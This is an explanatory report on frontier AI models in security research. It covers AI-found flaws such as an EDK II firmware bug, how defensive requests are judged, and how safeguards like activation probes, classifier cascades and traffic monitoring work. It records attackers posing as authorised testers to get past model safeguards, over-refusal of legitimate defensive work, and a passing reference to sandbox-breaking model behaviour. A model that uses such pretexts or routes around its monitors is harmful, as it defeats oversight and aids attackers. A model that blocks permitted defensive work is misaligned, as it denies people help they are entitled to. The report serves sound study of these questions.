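# Security research with frontier AI models: defensive use and the circumvention of safeguards

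## How security researchers find and fix flaws, and what AI models now do

Security researchers look for flaws in software and hardware so that the makers can repair them before anyone abuses them. The most important are vulnerabilities, which are flaws someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow, such as letting a stranger read private files or take over the machine. People have hunted for vulnerabilities for decades by reading code and running automated tools over it. During 2026, the strongest AI models, which the industry calls frontier models, took on a large part of the searching and some of the repair.

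Attackers can use the same skills. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a program and show that it is real may maintain the program or may be planning to break into a company that runs it, and the request can read the same either way. Knowledge and capabilities that can be used to protect or to harm are called dual use. AI developers therefore limit what their models will do in security, and those limits also stop people whose job is defence. Which tasks the limits block depends on the details of the work, which are easiest to see in the history of one flaw.

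### One flaw, from discovery to repair

CVE-2026-97631 is a vulnerability in EDK II, the open-source code on which most manufacturers base their UEFI firmware. This firmware starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. The flaw is a faulty calculation, dating from April 2008, in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, as companies do when they set up servers in bulk. Google found it with AI in May 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found it separately with AI in early September, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

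Google's firmware team used a review pipeline built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer looks at anything, the pipeline cross-checks suspected flaws, drops duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic's unreleased internal model worked from the source code alone. Among older tools, static analysers scan code for suspicious patterns without running it, and fuzzers feed a program malformed input until it crashes. InfoQ (2026) reported the security researcher Thomas Ptacek as saying that static analysers produce large numbers of hypothetical bugs that people must sort at great expense, while fuzzers produce crashes without context, which can stay unresolved for months. An AI agent forms a hypothesis, tries to confirm it and explains how the bad input gets in.

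A suspected flaw may be harmless because the faulty line never runs or another check catches the bad input first. Researchers confirm that a vulnerability is real with a proof of concept, which is a minimal demonstration of it. Google's team went well beyond the minimum by starting an unsigned operating system on a machine with Secure Boot, the check meant to prevent that, switched on. Such a demonstration is also an exploit, meaning code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect such as access to a system. How much more work it takes to turn a minimal proof into a working attack varies from flaw to flaw. In this case, an attacker who reaches a machine during the short window when it boots over the network can always crash it, but needs to know the exact firmware build to run code on it.

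Next the finder privately reports the flaw to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. Some software makers encourage such reports with a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the industry's convention is to publish the flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, which gives users time to update. In this case there was hardly anyone to tell, because the package that contains the flaw had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February TianoCore, the project that runs EDK II, had ranked it first among its unmaintained packages.

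So Anthropic sent a fix along with its report. Its model wrote the fix, versions of it for older releases, rules for detecting an attack, and unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the repaired code behaves as it should. The company's researchers verified all of this before the fix went to the maintainers. Testing a patch normally means rerunning the proof of concept to confirm that it fails, then checking that ordinary functions still work.

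The fix entered EDK II on 15 October, according to the chronology in AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), and TianoCore published its advisory on 22 October, rating the severity 9.5 out of 10. The flaw's CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies it in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The advisory came about five months after Google's discovery, well beyond the conventional 90 days. Repaired source code does not protect a server until the manufacturer ships new firmware and the owner installs it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise listed its first corrected builds in mid-November. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach the machines in use.

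### Why defenders build attacks and attackers read patches

Defenders write attack code to confirm that suspected flaws are real, to decide which to fix first, and to learn whether anyone would notice an intrusion. A penetration test is an attack on a whole system to find its weaknesses, carried out with permission from someone with authority over it. This permission is called authorisation, and often nothing in the technical steps themselves distinguishes the tester from a criminal intruder. Testers also combine flaws, because two that seem minor separately can together give an attacker access to a machine.

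Attackers also learn from the advisories and patches that defenders publish. An advisory names the faulty component, and anyone who compares the patched code with the old code can locate the flaw, which remains on every machine that hasn't been updated. AI has made it faster to turn this information into an exploit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for security work, needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows kernel vulnerability that was already public. Organisations that take a month to test and install updates always took a risk, but they could once count on attackers needing time too. For the EDK II flaw, ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) listed three public repositories with reported exploit code by 2 December, but no known attacks.

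Keeping a flaw secret would not solve this, because users who never hear of it have no reason to hurry an update, and others can still find it. The EDK II bug went unreported for 18 years before two teams using AI models found it within about four months of each other. Criminals or states with comparable models could presumably have found it too.

### The models and their safeguards

Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on security work, is for users Anthropic has approved. Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, suspended access to both soon afterwards, and later restored it. It released version 5.2 of each in November. Claude Opus is a separate, less capable line. When Fable's safeguards block a security request, Opus 4.8 answers instead,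 which is called a fallback.

OpenAI's counterparts are two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two specialised versions for approved security researchers, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August as a version of Sol that refuses less often and has extra training in finding unknown vulnerabilities and building exploits.

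Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic began in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, to about 50 organisations that build or defend critical software, so that they could fix flaws in it before equally capable models became common. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged the project with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for security professionals, into a single scheme with three levels of access.

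In this report, "safeguards" means all the measures that limit misuse of a model, which are used in layers. Training teaches the model to decline some requests. Classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, check requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and block what they classify as dangerous, along with a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. Access rules reserve the less restricted versions for approved users. Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that shows only across many requests, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Before the June launch, the company also ran a bug bounty that invited outsiders to look for ways past the safeguards.

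### What the models can do at each step

The greatest change has been in finding flaws. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes this rise along with an improvement in the AI-written reports that maintainers receive, which were mostly worthless a year earlier and are now good.

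The best-known single result comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla credited an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities that Firefox 150 fixed in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes two versions earlier. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official advisory lists only three CVE numbers credited to Claude, and infers that many of the 271 were probably less severe. Software makers sometimes group several bugs under one CVE number, so the two counts need not match. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the vulnerabilities. On that account, the model added speed and volume, which still matter a lot because elite researchers are few and a browser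 is very large.

Newer models are finding more flaws, even in code that earlier models have already searched. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Such a test may overstate a model's ability, because some of the published flaws may have been in its training data. Mozilla's report is stronger evidence, though Mozilla is a close partner of Anthropic's. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1, in a browser where each earlier round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find".

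Models are now also used to find logic bugs, which older tools mostly miss. A logic bug makes software break one of its own unwritten rules without crashing, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes doesn't detect it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models for this and found that the simplest worked best. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that the bugs found included previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux and the compiler for the programming language Rust.

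Models can now also do much of the next step, turning a flaw into a demonstration, which used to take specialists. Anthropic says that in April its Mythos Preview model wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities. The oldest bug Anthropic found with that model was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that by October an unreleased successor had produced five complete attack chains against widely used browsers and operating systems, which needed little or no action from the victim. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities that worked in combination in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They validated the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix under CVE-2026-15903.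 These are developers' accounts of their own products, but a patch from another company is fairly good evidence that a flaw was real.

The pace drops after that. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software. The figures on 2 November were as follows.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
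| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched the flaw | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without the outside review, so the rows do not form a simple funnel. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis, so the top figure is not a count of vulnerabilities. The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. There is some doubt about the record-keeping. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November, mainly after finding duplicates, and the security company VulnCheck reported many discrepancies in a critical review of the public ledger, though it still called such tools incredibly valuable for discovery. These problems do not change the overall pattern, in which about one in eight reported flaws had a patch.

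The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for analysing compiled programs, describes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) signing up for Anthropic's free scanning service and getting 372 reports by email at one in the morning. Each report included steps to reproduce the flaw. Every report could be tested, and none turned out to be mistaken. The project's rules call for fixing and disclosing any known vulnerability within 24 hours, but radare2 is one person's hobby. By May, other maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports down.

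Models could also write the patches, though the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product for businesses, customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the software company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 repair six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities under varied conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved, and few patches passed. Often the model closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests without fixing the root cause.

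Six difficult cases and two models that their makers have since surpassed are too little evidence to establish how well AI patches ordinary bugs in December 2026, and the EDK II fix shows that a model's patch can be sound when experts check it. But the failures that Mierczuk and colleagues describe create a problem for anyone who wants models to fix flaws without helping to attack them. A patch that blocks only the original proof of concept will pass a test that reruns only that proof of concept, so someone has to try to exploit the flaw another way to find out whether it is fixed.

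## What makes a request defensive

Checking a repair can involve attacking the repaired program. Whether that work counts as defensive depends on whether "defensive" describes the task (the technical action requested), the target (the system the action touches), the requester's authority over that target, or the purpose (what the requester intends to do with the result). An engineer who updates their own company's server is doing defensive work by all four criteria, but much security work meets only some of them.

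### Task, target, authority and purpose

Even a task as defensive as installing a patch can be part of an attack. In *Patching for persistence*, written for the security company Red Canary, Johns, Brook and Edmonds describe an attacker who broke into cloud servers through a known flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. After setting up other ways to get back in, the attacker downloaded and installed the official fix. The researchers think the attacker probably wanted to hide the break-in from vulnerability scanners and keep out rivals whose attacks might alert the owner. The task was defensive, but the attacker had a hostile purpose and no authority over the servers. The researchers advise administrators who find a patch in place to also ask who installed it and why.

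A penetration test has the opposite combination, an attack with a protective purpose and the owner's permission. That permission can be disputed. In September 2019, police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested Justin Wynn and Gary De Mercurio of the security firm Coalfire Labs for breaking into the county courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired them to do so under a signed contract. The local police did not know of the plan and said that the state court administration lacked the authority to let testers into the building, Security Today (2020) reported. Both men faced burglary charges until prosecutors dropped the case on 30 January 2020, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two men say the settlement that ended years of litigation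 confirms that their work was legitimate from the first day.

Someone can have a good purpose without having permission. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way that avoids harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. The definition does not require the owner's permission. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not meet it, even if they call their work research. Conversely, an administrator may have permission to scan a company's servers and still plan to sell the results.

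The target can also make it harder to judge whether a request is defensive. Anyone may attack their own copy of an open-source program without asking, but a flaw in that copy is also in everyone else's, so a harmless target can yield a dangerous result. Bug bounty hunters attack other people's products under rules the owners have published. Under the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, such research counts as internal use, as does work on an organisation's own code, but testing a client's systems needs separate approval. Malware analysts take apart programs whose creators would certainly object, but nobody thinks the analysts need their permission.

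### How researchers describe their work

In published accounts, much defensive work starts with code that the researcher owns or maintains, such as a company reviewing its own product for flaws. Other work starts with a flaw someone has already reported, which the researcher reproduces, fixes and tests. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, calls this the "find, fix, and test loop" that defenders run every day. She used the phrase in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote in June 2026 in response to an Amazon report on Fable's safeguards.

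Malware analysts say they study a malicious program to learn what it does and how to detect it. Penetration testers name the client and the agreed scope. De Mercurio and Wynn call their courthouse job an "adversarial simulation" and say the client had approved physical tests at five locations.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 everyday requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students asked for help with malware analysis, vulnerability assessment, incident response and system hardening (closing off settings and services an attacker could use). They also asked about passwords, firewalls, network scans and logs. All of this work was defensive in purpose, and the organisers had approved it. But a student who asks how a piece of malware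 survives a restart uses the same words as someone who wants to write malware that does so.

Anthropic treats some of these tasks as safe whoever asks. In July 2026 it published a list of the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow. The list classes malware reverse engineering and the repair of known vulnerabilities as benign. It classes penetration testing and exploit development as high-risk, though Anthropic called them part of security professionals' daily work. The company wrote that legitimate work in this group differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Testing a patch is not on the list. It belongs with the repair of known vulnerabilities, but it also requires someone to trigger the flaw, which is the first step in developing an exploit.

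### Why a patch test has to trigger the flaw

Suppose a photo program displays captions stored inside image files. Each file records the length of its caption. The program reserves memory for 200 characters but copies as many as the recorded length, so a longer caption overwrites other data in neighbouring memory. An engineer adds a check that rejects any caption over 200 characters and wants to know whether it fixes the problem.

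To test the patch, the engineer needs a file that the old version handles wrongly, such as a photo with a caption of 300 characters. When the old version opens this file under a tool that detects bad memory writes, the tool reports an error and stops the program. The new version rejects the file and keeps running. If both versions handled the file correctly, as they do a photo with a 40-character caption, the engineer would learn nothing about the patch. If both failed, either the patch would be incomplete or the test would be checking something else. The engineer then opens some ordinary photos, including one with a caption of exactly 200 characters, to make sure the new check doesn't reject valid files.

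Researchers call this requirement the fail-to-pass criterion. The test must fail on the faulty code and pass on the developer's fix. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) recounts that Mündler and colleagues defined the criterion in 2024 for SWT-Bench, a benchmark for AI-written tests. The file with the 300-character caption meets it, but the file is also a proof of concept, because it crashes the program for anyone who opens it in the old version. The engineer could avoid making such a file by reviewing the patch themselves or asking a model to judge it. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) includes both among the usual ways to check a patch, but only running the program shows directly whether the flaw is gone.

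*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) runs each proof of concept ten times, because some flaws depend on the order of two operations and show up only on some runs. It accepts the patch only if no run produces a crash related to the flaw. It then runs the project's regression tests, which check that older functions still work, and finally the test that the project's developers wrote for the flaw.

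These steps can still miss a partial patch, such as one that rejects captions of exactly 300 characters but accepts 301. *PatchBench* (2026) therefore generates variants of the proof of concept that reach the same flaw in other ways, along with harmless inputs to check that the program still works.

### How far such a test is from an attack

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far a proof of concept is from an attack. The benchmark's 430 tasks come from published vulnerabilities and security competitions, and in each one a model has to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept and write an exploit. One example is a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The explanation describes how one PHP function mishandles errors and can write outside its own memory. The proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory checker. A public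 exploit gives an attacker remote control of the server.

Three security experts used a four-level scale to rate how much work would remain for each of the 430 flaws if someone already had a minimal proof of concept.

| What the proof of concept provides | What an attacker still needs | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the faulty code can run, such as a crash | Major new research by an expert exploit developer | 23.0% |
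| A limited effect that the attacker controls | Further work by a seasoned vulnerability researcher | 13.5% |
| A strong, reusable capability, short of the final goal | Adaptation by an experienced attack engineer | 18.6% |
| The final goal, or something very close to it | A different command, file name or similar detail | 44.9% |

The over-long photo caption belongs in the top row. It crashes the program, but an attacker who wants to run code on the victim's computer still has most of the work to do. A flaw that lets a website visitor run commands on the server belongs in the bottom row. A tester shows that the flaw is real by making the server run a harmless command, and an attacker only has to replace that command with a harmful one. The patch test for such a flaw therefore contains nearly everything an attack needs.

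The shares describe only this benchmark, not vulnerabilities in general. Almost half of the flaws come from Vulhub, a collection of ready-made vulnerable web applications and services, and nearly a third from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, so the benchmark probably over-represents easily exploited flaws. The experts also found the judgement hard. Any two of them gave a flaw the same level only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether it belonged in the upper or lower half of the table.

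An experiment by Saebo and colleagues supports the ranking, since a proof of concept helped most overall where the experts had said little work remained. The researchers asked two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from. For flaws in the bottom row, the proof of concept raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 and the other's from 21 to 26. For flaws in the row above, they rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18, out of 24. The test also included nine flaws from the top row for which the researchers had no known exploit to compare with, and neither model exploited any of them. These numbers are small, and the nine flaws may have been especially hard.

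The researchers checked many of the exploits much as an engineer checks a patch, by running each one against a vulnerable copy of the program and a repaired copy. They counted it as a success only if it recovered a hidden secret from the vulnerable copy and failed on the repaired one. So code that works on the old version and fails on the new one isn't necessarily a test. That depends on what it does to the old version, and for nearly half the flaws in this benchmark, even a minimal demonstration does roughly what an attacker would want.

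### Why nobody can settle intent from the text alone

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that looking for signs of who is asking and why does not work as a way for a model to judge requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the research. One of their examples is a request to scan a private Python codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious weaknesses in web applications.

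The same correct answer from a model can help both defenders and attackers. A developer who submits their company's code can use the model's findings to repair it, while a thief who submits a stolen copy can use the same findings to break in. The model can't make a correct answer useful to the developer alone.

The next premise is that the request does not contain the facts that distinguish the developer from the thief, which are how the person got the code and what will happen to the findings. The word "private" does not distinguish them, because the thief could also use it truthfully.

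A user can state those facts by saying that the code belongs to their company and that they want to fix it, but anyone can write this, and the model has no way to check it. Attackers have a strong reason to make the same claim, since they want to look like the people the model is meant to help. The claim becomes weaker evidence as attackers learn how defenders write. Linder and colleagues conclude that a model cannot rely on stated purpose, and that decisions should be based on the technical content of the request. Someone who lies about why they want an exploit must still ask for it, or for its parts, at some point.

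The argument is sound within its scope, but a stated purpose can still be useful evidence. Honest users almost never say that they intend a crime, so such a statement is good evidence of bad intent. Anthropic therefore forbids any request with stated malicious intent, even at the highest level of verified access. Linder and colleagues, by contrast, had their experts ignore stated intent, whether it sounded good or bad. Their argument also concerns only what is in the request, so it leaves open whether a developer could learn about a user in some other way.

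### Judging a request by its content

In place of intent, Linder and colleagues propose rating each request on five dimensions.

Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack that the model would carry out if it fully complied. In the codebase example, a scan for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. A scan for vulnerabilities contributes a little, because the attacker still has to exploit what it finds. The contribution becomes meaningful if the user also asks for exploits. If the user also asks the model to find machines that run vulnerable code and attack them, the model would carry out nearly all of the attack.

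Offensive risk is the expected harm if the user is hostile. It depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how far it could spread, and whether anyone could detect or undo it. Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the model's answer, regardless of what the user already knows. An answer that a beginner could find with a web search gives an attacker little uplift, meaning little ability beyond what existing tools provide.

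The other two dimensions measure what would be lost if the model refused. Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation, and expected frequency is how often legitimate users make such a request. The researchers judge harm one answer at a time, because a small number of skilled attackers causes a large share of the damage, but they add up the benefit across all the people who would ask.

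The experts' ratings for two requests show how the dimensions work together. In the first, a user asks the model to review a company's DNS settings and suggest safer ones. DNS is the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. In the second, a user supplies login details for a company's cloud storage and asks the model to gather files that seem to hold passwords, then erase the access logs.

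| Dimension | Review of DNS settings | Collection of password files |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | 3 to 10 years' experience | 1 to 3 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Limited |
| Expected frequency | Quite uncommon | Low |

The two requests have the same offensive risk, presumably because a bad change to DNS can cut off or misdirect a company's traffic. Both are fairly rare, and the DNS review takes more expertise. The main difference is that the DNS review does almost none of an attacker's work and has a clear benefit.

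A developer can turn such ratings into rules. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and it would refuse even the DNS review. Two looser rules, which use all five dimensions, would allow it. Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three, and they expect the strictest to block many legitimate requests. The developer has to decide how much risk to accept.

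The paper also compares its method with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. ATT&CK puts two requests under the same technique because both ask how to make a script start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky, less complex and more common, since administrators do this routinely. The comparison shows why a catalogue of attack techniques is a poor guide to which requests a model should refuse. The ratings look inconsistent at one point, though, because the paper says the Windows request has "meaningful defensive relevance" but rates its defensive benefit as negligible.

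The evidence for the framework is modest. In one test, three frontier models refused one version of a request and carried out another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its introduction. This shows that the models were inconsistent, but not that a model using the five dimensions would do better, because nobody has yet built one and measured it. Experts developed the dimensions through discussion. They wrote sample requests, rated them, and looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions, then revised the dimensions until they could find no obvious pairs of that kind. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary for general readers, describes the result as a synthesis of expert judgement and not an objective measurement.

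The framework has two practical limits. First, experts rated every request by hand, and a model that serves millions of people would need an automatic system. The experts also sometimes disagreed, for example about how much experience a task required, and their sense of how common a request is depended on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues suggest using data on real requests to measure how common each kind is. Second, the framework rates each request by itself, so an attacker who spreads a job over many small requests may get a low rating for each one. The researchers therefore want developers to combine the framework with controls that assess a user's requests together.

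None of the five dimensions covers the requester's authority over the target, so a penetration tester with a signed contract and an attacker who ask for the same exploit receive the same rating. Any rule based on that rating that is strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop the tester.

### Claims of authority that a model cannot check

If models believed everyone who claimed to be a security tester, honest testers would face fewer refusals, but attackers could get help by making the same claim, and some have already posed as testers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that the attackers in a campaign it calls GTG-1002 presented themselves as legitimate security testers. A model that believed no such claims, however, would treat every honest tester as a suspect. Claiming authorisation may even make some models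 more likely to refuse, since Campbell and colleagues found more refusals among requests that stated it.

Supporting documents do not solve the problem, because a model can't tell from an uploaded contract whether the signature is genuine or whether the signer had authority over the system. Federal prosecutors face similar claims under the Department of Justice policy, where calling something research does not automatically excuse it. But they have time to investigate and can look at what the researcher did with the flaw, while a model has to decide before anything has happened, usually within seconds.

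A request gives a model the task and part of the target, such as code or a server's address, but often not who owns the target. Users can state their authority and purpose, but the model cannot verify these claims from the request alone. A developer that wants to take them into account has to get evidence elsewhere, for instance by checking users' identities before they start.

Even then, Anthropic takes some of the evidence on trust. Before it relaxes its safeguards for penetration testing, it asks companies' and governments' own red teams, the staff who play the attacker in security exercises, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An organisation that has given its name and address has more to lose from a false answer than an anonymous user does. Asking the owner of every system instead would be slow and would not always produce a clear answer.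 In Iowa, the state court officials would have confirmed that they had ordered the break-in, but the local police would have said that the officials had no right to order it.

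## Why models refuse security work

Anthropic applies several safeguards to each request made to Fable, and any of them can cause a refusal. For example, the engineer who repaired the photo program might ask Fable 5 for an image file with a 300-character caption to test the fix. The model may decline, or Anthropic's classifiers may block the exchange. Even if Fable writes the file, Anthropic may review the exchange later.

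### What happens to a request

Anthropic trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and this training seems to interfere with harmless work very rarely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, tested without any added classifiers, refused 0.03% of questions on sensitive subjects that a model ought to answer. It avoided giving harmful help on 97.09% of harmful questions. The questions covered 16 policy areas, not just security, but the result suggests that when Fable refuses harmless security work, the cause is usually a classifier rather than the model's training.

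The classifiers work in two stages. The first is a probe, a small classifier that screens all of Fable 5's traffic. It looks for telltale patterns in activations, the large sets of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally while processing it. The probe passes anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate language model trained for this job. That model takes the probe's output into account when deciding whether to block the conversation.

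A harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier, so the probe needs a low threshold for flagging. The second classifier can then clear harmless conversations that the probe has flagged. Using two stages presumably also saves money. Fable computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds little work, whereas running a second language model on every conversation would be slow and expensive.

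To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from its own automated testers over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, running commands and using tools, because these make large-scale misuse possible. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on very similar safeguards and found that they detected risky keywords and also the broader pattern of an operation, once enough of its pieces had appeared together.

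Safeguards can block work late in a task. In the ExploitBench test, a model builds exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of its 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns of work. A researcher doing similar but legitimate work could be well into it before being blocked.

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a blocked request to Fable goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable get no automatic fallback by default, so they have to plan for blocked requests themselves. Opus 4.8 has its own, looser cyber safeguards and may also refuse.

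How much the user loses in a fallback depends on the task. On CyberGym, where a model reproduces known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of tasks at the first attempt and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. Mythos 5 turned Firefox crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. An engineer reproducing a known bug can therefore do nearly as well with the weaker model, but an exploit developer loses most of what Fable could have offered. At the launch, CyberScoop called the help that users would still get from Opus 4.8 impressive, though not unique.

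Anthropic's last safeguard is to store traffic for 30 days and search it afterwards for misuse spread over many requests, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. When it announced this rule in June, Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. It has since developed an alternative for businesses, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. With this, the data stays on the customer's own cloud systems, where automated monitoring checks it, and by default the customer does any human review. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still gives 30 days as the default for Mythos. Until the alternative is ready, eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program can keep any existing agreement that Anthropic stores nothing.

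### The four categories of July 2026

The classifiers need a definition of what to block. The list that Anthropic published in July 2026 sorts security tasks into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's treatment in July | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, log tampering, writing or debugging malware | Block | Attackers gain far more than defenders |
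| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, exploit development, password attacks, tests of industrial control systems | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors | Everyday security work, but designed to imitate an attack |
| Low-risk dual use | Scans of publicly accessible systems, search for flaws that other models can find, tests of encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large fraction | People use these mostly for defence |
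| Benign use | Secure coding, repair of known flaws, log analysis, firewall configuration, security training | Allow, apart from mistakes | Little or no chance of abuse |

Anthropic accepts that every security skill has some protective use, and notes that defenders regularly practise evading detection tools and moving data out of a network. It still prohibits both because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. Sometimes a prohibited task is closely related to a benign one. Anthropic treats taking malware apart and analysing logs as benign, but prohibits debugging malware and tampering with logs. The benign tasks reveal what an attacker did, while the prohibited ones would help carry out an attack.

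Anthropic could not tell legitimate users from malicious ones, so a blocked penetration test does not indicate whether the test is legitimate. Most entries in the high-risk category are defined by the task, but a few depend on the target. A security assessment of an industrial control system, the core of a telephone network or a payment system is high-risk even if the method is routine.

The list excludes some activities that people associate with hacking, such as scams without malware, cheating in games and automated captcha solving. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful.

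For work that the list doesn't cover, such as testing a repair, the classifier's decision depends heavily on how much of the job its input includes. It is more likely to block the request for the engineer's image file if the input leaves out the repair that led to the request.

### Flaws that other models cannot find

The high-risk category included finding "high-uplift" vulnerabilities, meaning those that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding these. Finding a flaw that such models can find was in the low-risk category, so the classification depended on what other companies' models could do.

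Security researchers and the US government have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic's argument starts from this view. Attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports and patches, so Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation, but it does not think the same risk justifies a ban on all searches for flaws. If many available models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable from finding it does not take any ability away from attackers, and defenders benefit if Fable finds and repairs it. But if Fable could reliably find very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify, attackers who got past its safeguards would gain an ability they could not get from another model.

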